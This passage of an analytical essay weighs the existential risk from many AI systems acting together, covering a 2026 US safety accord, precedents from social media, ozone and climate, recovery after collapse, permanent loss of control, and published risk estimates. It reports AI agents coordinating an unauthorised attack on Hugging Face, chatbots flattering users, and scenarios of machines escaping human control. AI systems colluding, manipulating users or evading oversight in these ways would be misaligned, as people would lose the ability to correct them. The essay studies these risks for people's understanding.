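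Jedlička warns against taking too much comfort from history. Societies have often escaped technological traps, but if they hadn't, there might be nobody left to record it. He also thinks that AI systems with greater mental abilities than ours could disrupt this self-correction in ways that no earlier technology did.

### Signs of correction, and of delay

*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 64% of American adults hold this view, while 27% think the pace is about right and 8% think it is too slow. About eight in ten say it is extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and a similar share say the same about protecting workers. Only about half say so about promoting innovation. Even leaders of AI companies have called for a slowdown so that regulation can catch up.

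People have to be concerned about a harm before society will correct it, but concern alone isn't enough. Few Americans think either major party would handle AI better, so a worried voter has no obvious way to turn that concern into policy. President Trump has resisted a slowdown because he fears that China would gain an advantage. People can also worry about AI in general without knowing which of its many uses is doing the damage.

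The American government has taken mild action. In September 2026, Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. On 3 December they agreed on deadlines. Each company is to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor by the end of the year, and to have minimum standards for its controls by 31 January 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The accord sets no penalty for missing these deadlines, as Faisal (2026) notes in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*.

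Companies had already promised much of this. In July 2023, seven of them, including four of the six, made voluntary commitments to President Biden. Fortune (2023) reported that some of these called for third-party oversight but didn't say who would do the auditing. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) says the companies meant them to last until regulations on the same issues came into force. More than three years later, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the White House was still considering whether to make its new accord binding. In the meantime, companies did let outsiders test some of their models, but governments adopted auditors much more slowly than ordinary users adopted AI.

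The accord also covers only part of the problem. The auditors will monitor the safety of each company's models, and the controls are meant to stop models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways. These measures might well prevent another attack like the one on Hugging Face, but they wouldn't detect a gradual loss of trust in the news, or a shortage of experienced staff in hospitals that use products from all six companies.

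A bill to ban superintelligent AI has a similar gap. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced it in September 2026, and it would also pause advanced AI development, the magazine *Reason* reported in November. Congress hasn't passed the bill. Even if it did, most of MISTER's causes could remain, since propaganda, surveillance and insecure refrigerators don't require superintelligence.

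AI itself can speed up repair, which is a large part of what Narayanan and Kapoor hope resilience will provide. For example, it helped researchers find the flaws in PHP, though hurried patches may have caused problems of their own. This kind of repair works best on faults that somebody can identify, such as a software bug that people can patch within hours, and distrust has no equivalent fix.

### What happened with social media

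Social media is the closest recent precedent for harm that builds up through ordinary use. Facebook opened to the general public in 2006 and had a billion users by 2012. The European Union's main law on the largest platforms began to apply in 2023. In December 2025, nineteen years after Facebook opened to the public, Australia barred children under sixteen from holding social media accounts. ChatGPT reached a billion users in less than four years. An equally slow response to AI would come long after people had reorganised their schools and offices around it.

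Such delays happen partly because gradual harm is hard to see. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of someone who keeps asking a chatbot whether a quarrel proves that other people can't be trusted. Each reply is sympathetic and reasonable, and a reviewer who checked any one of them would find nothing wrong. But over several weeks, the chatbot learns which explanations the person accepts, and the person finds it harder to consider other views of the quarrel.

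People tend to overlook harm that builds up gradually because no single moment draws attention to it, a tendency that has been called "trajectory neglect." The causes of such harm are also hard to establish. If a lonely person talks to a chatbot every evening, the chatbot may be making them lonelier, or they may talk to it because they were already lonely. Averages can also hide differences between people. In one study of adolescents, social media use was associated with higher well-being for some, lower well-being for others, and little or no difference for the rest.

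Experiments on chatbots have produced mixed results. Li and colleagues cite a three-week study in which people who used a flattering chatbot became less satisfied with their real social lives. In a four-week study, researchers assigned people different kinds of chatbots and conversations and found no significant difference in outcomes. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, but their heavier use may have been a symptom rather than a cause. Other researchers have found that AI companions temporarily reduce loneliness.

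Governments may be slow to act partly because they don't know whether there is anything to correct. Researchers still disagree about how much damage social media has done, and a government that banned it in 2008 might have been wrong to do so. A serious harm from AI could go unrecognized for years for the same reason. Chatbots could also do more harm than social media, because a feed mostly chooses among existing posts, while a chatbot can write a new argument in answer to a user's latest doubt and, if it has a memory, return to the subject the next week. Li and colleagues present this difference as a reason for longer studies, not as proof that chatbots do more harm.

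### The ozone layer and the climate

People have sometimes corrected a worldwide harm that was building up before it was too late. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in many spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy the ozone that protects life from ultraviolet light. The United States banned CFCs from most spray cans in 1978, before anyone had seen serious damage. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol two years later and tightened it repeatedly, until countries had ended almost all production of these gases. In 2022, United Nations scientists expected the ozone layer to return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

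The common gas CFC-11 stays in the atmosphere for roughly fifty years, so about 2% of it disappears each year. This rate is r in the repair model. Nobody could increase it, so governments had to reduce d, the harm itself.

Several things made this easier. A few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and they could develop substitutes. Richer countries paid poorer ones to switch, and treaty members restricted trade with countries that stayed out. Scientists could also check whether countries were complying. In 2018 they reported an unexplained rise in CFC-11 emissions, which other researchers traced largely to eastern China, and within about two years the emissions had fallen again.

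The response to climate change has gone much less well. Governments signed a treaty on it in 1992, yet the world now emits over 60% more carbon dioxide from fossil fuels than in 1990. Emissions are hard to cut because almost everyone contributes, cheap energy supports most of the economy, and much of the damage falls on people in other countries or later generations. Part of the carbon dioxide will stay in the atmosphere for thousands of years. The cost of solar power fell by about 90% between 2010 and 2023, which is real progress, but progress overall has been slow. AI adds to the difficulty. *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025) notes that Google's emissions were 51% higher in 2024 than in 2019, despite more efficient equipment and more renewable power.

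Vredenburgh sees the response to climate change as a reason for pessimism about AI, and explains how even cautious governments could fail. Under the precautionary principle, roughly, governments should avoid policies with a significant chance of very serious harm. But the principle doesn't specify whether to judge each decision separately or all of them together. Suppose a thousand AI products each remove 0.008 points of resilience a year. Together they remove 8 points a year, and in the basic model society collapses. Banning any one product would raise the level at which resilience settles only from 20 to 20.08, so a regulator who considered them one at a time would approve them all.

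The ozone case shows that governments can deal with small harms that add up. Each can of hairspray did very little damage, but every can released the same few gases, so it was natural to regulate them as a group. AI products don't have such an obvious common ingredient. A hiring program and a chatbot for lonely teenagers may run on the same model, but they weaken different things, and different officials regulate them.

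Some AI harms resemble those of CFCs, which could be replaced in refrigerators by gases that work just as well and spare the ozone layer. Only a few companies train the most capable models, and if one of those models flatters its users, its developer can correct it for hundreds of millions of people with one update. This is harder for models that people have already downloaded. Other harms are more like those of carbon dioxide, because they come from the very thing that customers want. For example, a company that buys AI to employ fewer people has no use for a version that keeps them all in work. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) argues that the risk from AI that replaces workers is difficult to manage at its source because people value its general abilities. Governments would mostly have to manage how AI enters society and make sure that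 people can still meet their basic needs.

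## When a catastrophe becomes permanent

The ozone layer can heal because sunlight keeps making ozone after people stop releasing the gases that destroy it. Other losses also destroy the means of repair. The last of the five premises is that the combined effect of many AI systems would destroy civilisation's means of recovery. The size of a disaster is weak evidence of whether it would do so.

### A chain of separate claims

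Sienicki and Sienicki propose a "pathway-and-barrier" approach, in which analysts describe the route to catastrophe as a chain of events and ask what would carry the harm forward at each link and what might stop it. The chain is roughly as follows: an AI process has harmful effects in the world, the effects spread, people fail to stop them, civilisation suffers a catastrophe, and the survivors can't preserve or rebuild enough to recover.

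Evidence for one link doesn't support the next. The attack on Hugging Face is good evidence that AI agents can do unauthorised harm and draw other agents into it, but it doesn't show whether the survivors of a worldwide famine could rebuild a steelworks.

If each of the five links has a 50% chance of holding once the previous ones have, the whole chain has a chance of about 3%. This is not very reassuring, because anyone can make an outcome look unlikely by dividing the route to it into more steps. The links may also share a cause. For example, a long power failure could disable the monitoring, the telephones and the repair crews together. If the first barrier still had a 50% chance of failing, but each of the other four then had a 90% chance of failing too, the whole chain would have a chance of about 33%. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore care more about what the barriers depend on than about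 how many there are.

They also point out that humanity's recovery rate can fall because efforts to prevent catastrophes have succeeded. Suppose the world faces a 9% chance of a mild catastrophe, which is permanent one time in a hundred, and a 1% chance of a severe one, which is permanent half the time. The existential risk is 0.59%, and humanity recovers from 94% of catastrophes. If governments then prevent all the mild ones, the existential risk falls to 0.5%, but humanity recovers from only 50% of the catastrophes that remain.

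Disempowerment follows a different series of steps, none of which is a disaster. Authority passes to AI systems, people's real influence shrinks, and the realistic ways of getting it back disappear. Most of the evidence about delegation concerns the first step, the transfer of authority.

### Why breakdown alone rarely means extinction

In a 2020 post on a forum for effective altruists, Luisa Rodriguez examined whether a collapse of civilisation would lead fairly directly to extinction. She thought extinction within a generation exceedingly unlikely if half the world's people died but roads, buildings and the climate were unharmed. She thought it very unlikely if 90% died amid wrecked infrastructure and severe cooling, and still fairly unlikely if 99.99% died, leaving 800,000 people. Her best guess was that extinction became more likely than not somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors.

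Food in shops and warehouses would give survivors one to ten years to learn to farm, and perhaps one to two billion people are already subsistence farmers. But skills learned in one place often don't work in another. The Franklin expedition, more than a hundred fit and well-supplied explorers, died slowly in the Arctic because they couldn't hunt as the local Inuit did. The Inuit survived there, though, and because humans live in so many places, there is usually someone who knows how to live in each.

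Rodriguez's toy calculation shows how much this helps. Suppose eight million survivors live in 800 groups of 10,000, and each group has a 99% chance of dying out. The chance that every group dies out is

0.99⁸⁰⁰ ≈ 0.03%

or about one in 3,000. With 80 groups of 100,000 and equally terrible odds for each, it is 45%, but it's hard to see why so large a group would nearly always vanish completely.

The calculation assumes that the groups' fates are independent, as Rodriguez acknowledges. If there were a 5% chance of something that killed people everywhere, such as a new plague that kept returning, the chance of extinction would be at least 5% however many groups there were. So it matters most whether AI would create a threat to all the groups that continues after the collapse. Software that has stopped running couldn't harm distant groups at the same time, and survivors would still have roads,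 tools and fields, much as in Rodriguez's mildest case.

AI could also contribute to extinction by helping someone make a weapon or by continuing to run while people starve. Kulveit and colleagues raise the second possibility when they argue that people who had lost enough influence might be unable to keep themselves alive. In that case, disempowerment would cause extinction, but only if the AI systems kept working.

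### What past collapses show

In *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), Ord calls the irrevocable collapse of civilisation "an extremely high bar". He was discussing climate change, and said he knew of no effect of it that could plausibly cause such a collapse. He argued that even if heat made much of the Earth uninhabitable, nobody who discovered a planet with a third of our land would conclude that civilisation was impossible there.

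History mostly supports him. The Black Death killed between a quarter and a half of Europeans, and European states survived it. Luke Kemp, who studies existential risk at Cambridge, has catalogued the lifespans of 300 states over five thousand years. *Humanity's Endgame*, Wismayer's profile of Kemp, reports that he found new states always emerged after a collapse, usually stronger than before, and that ordinary people often did well in the meantime. Average height around the Mediterranean stopped increasing under Rome and began increasing again after it declined. The Black Death also reduced inequality and hastened the end of feudalism.

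In the Americas, European diseases may have killed as much as 90% of the population. Indigenous peoples survive, and some have regained land and self-government, but they have never regained control of the two continents. The deaths alone don't explain this, because populations can grow back, as Europe's did. Colonists had also taken the land before Indigenous populations could recover.

### Could survivors rebuild industry?

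In *How long until recovery after collapse?*, Jehn (2024) estimates that going from hunting and gathering to modern industry would take about 5,000 years, with a range of 3,400 to 8,500. This includes about 2,000 years to establish farming, 2,500 to reach something like medieval England, and 500 to industrialise. These figures come from typical cases under good conditions. Jehn is fairly confident about the middle stage, because several civilisations went through it independently, but much less confident about the last, because industrialisation arguably happened only once, in Britain, and spread from there.

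A single industrial revolution tells us little about how often they occur. In a second piece, a draft from 2019–20, Rodriguez mentions historians who think that Rome and Song dynasty China came close to having one, which would suggest that the conditions aren't very rare. If Britain was instead extremely lucky, and industry had only a one in ten chance of appearing as early as it did, the expected wait from the start of farming to industry would be about 90,000 years.

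Unlike the first farmers, survivors could take engines apart, read old textbooks and melt down refined metal. Rodriguez guessed that these advantages would make recovery 3 to 90 times as fast as the original development, and put the odds of eventually regaining a technological civilisation between 97% and 99.99%.

Those odds look better than they are, because Rodriguez assumes that survivors will rebuild if they live long enough, and whether they would is most of what we want to know. She estimates how long recovery would take, then calculates the chance that a natural disaster would wipe people out first, at a rate of one in 870,000 a year. She warns that parts of the draft are probably wrong, and she has since become less optimistic, mainly because extreme warming could make farming harder for hundreds of thousands of years.

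### A world with no outside helper

Societies have often recovered quickly because others hadn't collapsed. Jehn notes that China cut the share of its workers in farming from about 80% to 25% in fifty years by using technology and knowledge from countries that had already industrialised. After a worldwide collapse there would be no such countries, so he expects this last stage to take the full 500 years. This lack of outside help is a better reason to worry about a connected world than Kasirzadeh's point that harm travels through it quickly.

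Modern society would also have further to fall than earlier ones did. Kemp compares it to a ladder that has lost its rungs, so the higher we climb, the further we drop. Before industrialization, between half and four fifths of people worked on the land, so most people already knew how to feed themselves when a state disappeared.

Small groups also can't simply restart the equipment they find. *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (2025) considers how people might make food without farms, and concludes that small groups of survivors would struggle to make the machinery or maintain the infrastructure this requires. Repairs are also much harder without power. A place that escapes the original disaster may still suffer its consequences. *Why I’m less optimistic than Toby Ord about New Zealand* argues that after a nuclear war, for instance, New Zealand might face the sudden end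 of world trade and perhaps more than a billion people trying to get in.

It isn't certain that the population would grow back either. *irrecoverable collapse*, a post on the forum where Rodriguez published her work, bases this on two recent essays by economists, who argue that the rapid population growth of the last few centuries was not automatic.

*Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2026) models civilisations that repeatedly collapse and recover. Two quantities in the model matter here, how much survives each collapse and how long recovery takes, and people can improve both in advance. The seed vault on Svalbard holds more than a million samples, and a "recovery kit" would preserve the basic knowledge of farming, medicine, materials and power. AI makes such preparations more necessary, because a town that keeps its medical knowledge in a chatbot instead of books loses that knowledge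 when the electricity fails.

The evidence suggests that a worldwide collapse could last for centuries or millennia, and that nobody has found a mechanism that would reliably make it permanent. Repeated collapse is perhaps the most likely one. If humanity had a 90% chance of recovering from each collapse, it would have only a 35% chance of recovering from ten in a row. A rebuilt society might well invent the same AI and depend on it in the same way, but its people would have had several thousand years to learn from the ruins.

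Ord cautions that a catastrophe may happen through a mechanism nobody has found yet. People were right to worry that nuclear weapons could end the world, decades before scientists identified nuclear winter in the early 1980s as a way it might happen. Ord therefore assigns some probability to climate catastrophes he can't explain. The same allowance seems appropriate for AI, though an unknown mechanism could equally make recovery easier than we think.

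### What could make a loss of control irreversible?

No government has kept power forever. Kemp found that a state's risk of ending rises over its first two centuries and stays high afterwards. Anyone who claims that humanity could lose control permanently has to explain why this pattern would no longer hold.

Kulveit and colleagues answer that even the worst regimes so far have needed people, so those that failed to meet people's basic needs eventually collapsed. Machines that could guard the buildings, run the power stations and make their own replacements would remove that limit. A general strike works because it disrupts services such as electricity, but if machines kept those services running, the strikers would lose their wages without causing that disruption.

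Less dramatic obstacles could come first. Kemp argues that states form where there are resources rulers can seize, weapons they can monopolise and land people can't easily leave. AI could strengthen all three conditions even if no AI system sought power, and the people who benefit would defend the arrangement. Competition would also make it harder to reverse, because the first country to go back to human officials might fall behind the rest.

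Lost skills are another obstacle. Sienicki and Sienicki describe an organisation that has the legal right to switch a system off, and can physically reach it, but has no other way of doing the work. They note that a shutdown succeeds only if people find the danger in time, can reach the parts responsible, and don't cause something worse by stopping them. This is easy for an AI that schedules one factory's deliveries, but much harder when thousands of organisations run systems that act on one another's output, because switching off one system may leave the wider process running.

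These obstacles differ in how long they would last. People can relearn a skill from books or by trial and error, even if it takes a generation or two. Entrenched interests can weaken too, as priorities change, allies quarrel and dictators die. So lost skills and entrenched interests would probably only delay people from regaining control, unless they lasted long enough for machines to stop needing people. After that, people's chances of regaining control would depend almost entirely on the machines, much as chimpanzees' chances of regaining their forests depend on us.

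Machines might not hold power forever either. They could break down, or their rivalries might give people an opening, as rivalries among empires sometimes helped colonies win independence. They might also hand control back, but that would depend wholly on their goodwill. People couldn't bring it about, so it would be strange to call the loss of control temporary just because it might happen. The argument's weak point is its earlier assumption that machines could maintain an entire industrial economy without people. Today's AI depends on human miners, electricians and chip-makers, who could all stop work.

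### If people lived well but no longer steered

Suppose all this happened, but the AI systems treated people well. People would be healthy, safe and rich, but would have no say in where civilisation was going. The usual definitions don't settle whether this would be an existential catastrophe, and the answer depends partly on values.

Ord writes that losing our potential means "getting locked into a bad set of futures", and his example of one in which civilisation survives is a world "with little or no value". Billions of long and happy lives don't seem to fit that description. But in an interview with Wiblin and colleagues, Ord explains the danger of AI in terms of control. Humans decide their own future in a way that blackbirds and orangutans don't, and he says we might create something that takes that position from us. Kulveit and colleagues also focus on control. They hold that humanity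 would lose an enormous part of its potential if it could no longer direct resources towards ends it had chosen, even if nobody's living standards fell.

The opposing argument starts from the fact that most people have never had much control. Medieval peasants did not control the course of civilisation, and a modern voter has one vote among millions. Kemp's history largely describes small groups ruling everyone else by force. If machines replaced those groups and treated people better, most people might think they had gained. Humans have also used their control badly, for example by practising slavery and building nuclear arsenals. On this view, how well lives go matters much more than who arranges them.

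A thought experiment about two worlds can separate welfare from control. In both, machines do all the work, and every person lives to 120 in good health, among friends, doing things they enjoy. The people and their daily lives are identical in the two worlds. In the open world, an assembly of citizens can change what the machines do, and every ten years it votes to leave things as they are. In the sealed world, an assembly votes the same way, but a vote for change would have no effect on the machines, and nobody there has ever found this out.

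Anyone who cares only about how lives go must consider the two worlds equally good. Many people will feel that the sealed world is worse, but perhaps only because they fear what its machines will do later. That fear would not apply if the machines were certain to treat people well for as long as there are people. Anyone who still thought the sealed world was worse would be objecting to the loss of control itself.

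Now suppose that after three hundred years both populations come to believe they have wronged wild animals, and want to give them half the land, at some cost to their own comfort. People in the open world do it, while people in the sealed world can't, and so live slightly more comfortably. If Europeans in 1700 had sealed their world, they might have made slavery permanent. People who can't act on a moral discovery are stuck with their ancestors' mistakes, however pleasant those are to live with. This seems to be the best argument that control has a value that welfare doesn't capture. A defender of the sealed world can reply that wise machines might have noticed the wrong two centuries earlier, in which case the open world would be stuck with its mistakes for longer.

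Reasonable people can disagree about whether it would be an existential catastrophe if people permanently lost control to machines that were guaranteed to treat them well. But nothing in a gradual loss of control would guarantee good treatment. Suppose that in each century there is a 5% chance that the machines' priorities turn against people, who can then do nothing about it. The chance of this happening is 40% within a thousand years and 92% within five thousand. The 5% rate is invented, and it might fall over time if the machines became more stable. Even so, someone who cares only about welfare has a strong reason to count an irreversible loss of control as existential, because people would need control to respond when things went wrong.

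### The nearest endpoint, and signs that the way back is closing

The combined effect of many AI systems could lead more directly to permanent disempowerment than to extinction or irreversible collapse. A breakdown tends to stop whatever caused it. If failing AI systems brought down the electricity grid, they would stop running too, and the survivors would be in charge, though poor and hungry. Disempowerment requires only that the systems keep working and that people keep finding them useful. It therefore takes fewer steps, which does not necessarily make it likely, and the last step, from dependence to permanent loss of control, has the least evidence behind it.

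That link can be measured. Suppose a city's warehouses hold eight days of food and an AI system directs the lorries. If human dispatchers could take over in two days, the city can switch the system off at any time. If the food companies would need six weeks to find and train dispatchers, switching it off means hunger, and officials will leave it on even if the law lets them switch it off. These numbers are made up, but any city could find its own with a yearly drill. Once taking over would take longer than the food would last, switching the system off would no longer be a practical option, even though nobody had voted to give it up.

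Long takeover times don't by themselves show a loss of control. No large city could manage without electricity for six weeks, yet people still decide how to run the grid. The warning is more serious when people no longer make the decisions either. It would matter if police forces and armies could act without the consent of any human below the very top, AI systems held money that no person could direct, or chip factories and power stations ran for months with nobody inside. Falling numbers of apprentices in essential trades would be an earlier but weaker sign, because a society that noticed could train more.

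The best evidence of whether a catastrophe is permanent would come from attempts to take back control from AI systems. Organisations already cancel AI projects that disappoint them, and as long as they can do this with large and important systems, recovery is still possible. An attempt that fails because voters changed their minds is ordinary politics. It would be far more worrying if a government tried for several years to return an essential service to human direction and failed despite having public support, legal authority and money.

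## How probable it is, and whether to treat it as an existential concern

Researchers have published many estimates of existential risk from AI, but none of the best-known ones gives a separate figure for the combined effect of many systems. Most cover every way AI could cause a disaster, including a single escaped machine and an engineered plague. These estimates can still serve as an upper limit, because someone who puts all existential risk from AI at 5% can't consistently put the part from combined effects any higher.

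### What the estimates measure

Carlsmith's estimate comes closest to covering this risk, because his argument allows for the combined power-seeking of many systems. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* he gave his six premises probabilities of 65%, 80%, 40%, 65%, 40% and 95%, each assuming the earlier ones are true. Multiplying them gives a risk of about 5% by 2070. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%.

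Carlsmith's fifth premise concerns aggregate effects, and he gives it a 40% probability. Even after misaligned systems have done a trillion dollars of damage, he thinks people will probably contain the problem before it disempowers nearly everyone. He expects frightening failures to prompt recalls, laws and treaties, and points out that countries have held back from human cloning, mainly for ethical reasons.

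Carlsmith's 5% doesn't measure the risk from the combined effect of many systems. It includes takeover by a single system, and it leaves out harm by AI that doesn't seek power, which excludes much of gradual disempowerment. The estimate is also very uncertain. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the total ranged from about 1% to 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10%, depending partly on his mood.

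Surveys of AI researchers cover all risks from AI. In 2023, AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers and asked 1,321 of them how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer was 5% and the mean 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is higher because some researchers gave very large numbers. Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart report in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* that between 38% and 51% of the survey's respondents, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. More than half also thought that AI's effects on misinformation, authoritarian control and inequality deserved substantial or extreme concern. Kasirzadeh expects harms like these to accumulate, but concern about each one doesn't measure their combined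 effect.

Forecasters with a good record tend to give lower probabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes a 2022 tournament, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, with 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters", people who had predicted short-term events unusually well. The median expert on AI gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The question did not count permanent disempowerment in which people survive, which is probably the outcome most closely related to a combined effect of many AI systems.

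The newest forecasts come from the same institute's expert panel, which it surveyed in May and June 2026. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the panel's estimates of the chance that, by 2100, an AI-related catastrophe will kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median estimate is 2% if AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and 10% if AI by then matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

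These forecasts concern global catastrophe, so estimating existential risk from them requires two corrections. The first lowers the estimate. If one in twenty such catastrophes were permanent, 10% would become 0.5%. The second raises it, because the forecasting question doesn't cover people losing control of their future without anybody dying, or a decline that kills a tenth of humanity over fifty years.

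The median expert on the panel gave a 62% chance that AI would cause at least one smaller disaster by 2050, meaning an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The forecasters most often expected it to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. A combined effect might begin this way, but an event could meet the $100 billion threshold and still cost less than Hurricane Katrina.

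### Systemic risk in the International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the assessment with the broadest government involvement, gives no probability. It drew on more than a hundred experts, including nominees from over thirty countries and international organisations. It defines systemic risks as those that result from the widespread deployment of highly capable AI across society and the economy, which is close to the idea of a combined effect. It examines two such risks, disruption of the labour market and threats to human autonomy.

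They put loss of control in a different category, malfunctions. In a footnote they distinguish active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine human oversight, from passive loss of control, in which people adopt AI so broadly that they rely on it too much. Their chapter on loss of control covers only the active kind, and they discuss scenarios like the passive kind only in part, under autonomy. As a result, passive loss of control, the danger closest to gradual disempowerment, receives less attention than either active loss of control or autonomy.

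Bengio and colleagues find that experts disagree widely about active loss of control. Some consider it implausible and others think it could end in extinction. They conclude that current systems show early signs of the necessary abilities, but not enough to pose the risk. They also describe the evidence on collusion and correlated failures among agents as limited.

Their evidence ends in December 2025, before hundreds of agents coordinated to attack Hugging Face. They define loss of control as requiring that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible, so even that attack, which was over within days, doesn't qualify.

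### Why the estimates differ so much

People who are already worried are more likely to answer questions about AI risk. Before a public event at Harvard, the audience's median estimate was around 50%, ten times the AI researchers' median for a similar question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes the gap partly to the audience having chosen to attend, and partly to changed wording and two years of progress in AI. Carlsmith admits to a similar problem, since the people he talks to most about AI risk are friends and colleagues who share his concern.

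A good forecasting record doesn't settle the question either. Superforecasters built their records on events near enough to check, and AI Impacts knows of no group that has shown skill at forecasting speculative events more than five years ahead.

The estimates also differ in what they count as "doom", which, as Grey and Segerie note, sometimes means extinction and sometimes includes permanent disempowerment. Reviews of the evidence differ in scope too. Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, judged the evidence for misaligned power-seeking "concerning but inconclusive". A footnote mentions interactions among many agents as a separate pathway, which the review does not cover.

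The panel's estimate of the probability of catastrophe was five times as high under rapid AI progress as under slow progress, and experts are unsure which to expect. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes roughly half of the variation in experts' forecasts to disagreement between them and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty.

Moderate disagreements can also multiply into large ones. Suppose two people agree that AI has new powers, that many people use it, and that there is a 50% chance its harms will combine. One thinks correction would then fail half the time, and that 30% of those failures would be permanent, which gives 7.5%. The other puts these chances at 5% and 2%, which gives 0.05%. They differ by a factor of 10 on one question and 15 on the other, so their results differ by a factor of 150. The Forecasting Research Institute's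 *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* reports a similar gap among 22 forecasters who tried to resolve their differences. The concerned group gave a 20% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, and the sceptics gave 0.12%.

### Multiplying premises and adding routes

The argument for an existential risk from the combined effect of many AI systems has five premises: AI brings new powers, it is widely deployed, its harms combine, correction fails, and the loss is permanent. If each premise has an 80% chance of being true and they are independent, the chance that all five are true is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. At 50% each, it is 0.5⁵, or about 3%.

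Both results could be badly wrong, because the premises affect one another. In a world with weak institutions, harms would be more likely to combine, correction would fail more often, and recovery would be harder. Suppose there is a 70% chance that we live in a world where each premise is 95% likely, and a 30% chance that we live in one where each is 45% likely. Each premise still has an overall chance of 80%, but the chance that all five are true is now

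0.7 × 0.95⁵ + 0.3 × 0.45⁵ ≈ 55%

Dependence between the premises can also make the catastrophe less likely. Combined harms are easier to notice than scattered ones, so people may correct them more often. If each premise has a 50% chance overall, but correction fails in only 20% of the cases where harms combine, the probability of catastrophe falls from about 3% to 1.25%.

Carlsmith avoids part of this problem by making each probability conditional on the earlier premises. He warns that it is hard to fully imagine the earlier premises being true, and that adding premises tends to lower the total. As a check, he compressed his six premises into three, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. That is mildly reassuring, though he already knew his first answer. He also treats the total as a lower bound, because a catastrophe could happen even if some of the premises were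 false.

Multiplying five equal probabilities also ignores what we already know about the combined effect. More than a billion people use AI, so the probability of wide deployment should now be higher than 50%. Nearly all the remaining uncertainty is about whether harms combine, whether correction fails and whether the loss is permanent.

Instead of multiplying premises, one can add up routes to catastrophe. If there are three independent routes, such as simultaneous failure, cascades among agents and gradual disempowerment, and each has a 5% chance, the chance of at least one is

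1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14%

If the routes always occurred together, the chance would be only 5%. They may well overlap, since a society that had handed control of its institutions to AI would also be more exposed to simultaneous failures. AI Impacts cautions that its ten arguments for existential risk often don't describe independent scenarios or rest on independent evidence. Adding up 5% for each of three descriptions of the same disaster would count that disaster three times.

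The sum can also be too low, because each of the three 5% estimates covers only disasters that one route could cause by itself. Some disasters might require two routes together. For example, a healthy society might survive a simultaneous failure, and a slow loss of skills might be harmless as long as nothing breaks, but the combination could be fatal.

### The case for treating it as existential

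A small chance of human extinction can outweigh a large chance of a lesser harm. About eight billion people are alive, so a 0.1% chance of extinction amounts to eight million expected deaths, roughly thirteen times as many as malaria causes in a year. Counting future generations as well makes the number far larger.

The weakness of this reasoning is that the 0.1% is invented. If the real chance is one in a million, the expected deaths fall to eight thousand. A government also needs to know how much a policy would reduce the chance, and that is usually even less certain. The stakes are a good reason to investigate the risk and buy cheap protection, but they can't justify an expensive policy without some evidence that it would work.

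A stronger reason for special attention is that there may be nobody to hold responsible. When the danger lies in one company's models, a government can deal with that company. In June 2026, for example, the American government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. But if agents from ten companies together caused a blackout, each company could truthfully argue that its agents would have been harmless alone. Bengio and colleagues also warn that it may be hard to establish when and how a failure among many agents occurred.

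Ordinary law has some answers to this. In 1980 California's supreme court heard the case of a woman who had developed a tumour after her mother took the drug DES while pregnant. She couldn't show which company had made the pills, so the court let her seek damages from the main manufacturers in proportion to their market shares. Courts could treat AI companies similarly. But compensation would be no use after an existential catastrophe.

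Safeguards also become more expensive once people depend on a system. Suppose keeping manual controls in a country's power stations costs $1 billion now, and reinstalling them later would cost $10 billion. Waiting is cheaper on average only if the chance of needing the controls is below 10%. If the country might need them before it could reinstall them, even a smaller chance would justify paying now.

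Governments that wait can also learn which safeguards work. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which acting early may lock in ineffective rules, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed. Early action is therefore most attractive when it preserves a choice, as keeping manual controls does, and less attractive when it commits a country to one theory of the danger.

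### The case against

Thorstad objects that policy on existential risk from AI has gone further than the arguments justify. The risk has been the subject of an international summit and a Californian bill, and has attracted hundreds of millions of dollars, so he thinks the case for it needs to be correspondingly strong. He adds that doubts about speculative threats make it more attractive to spend money on poverty, global health and climate change. He is responding to arguments about power-seeking AI, but his criticism applies at least as much to the combined effect of many AI systems, because nobody has worked out the steps of that argument in comparable detail.

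The strength of the argument matters, but how strong it needs to be depends on what it is meant to justify. Small precautions require much less evidence than drastic measures, so an uncertain argument can support a yearly drill at a water company even if it can't support a worldwide ban on AI agents.

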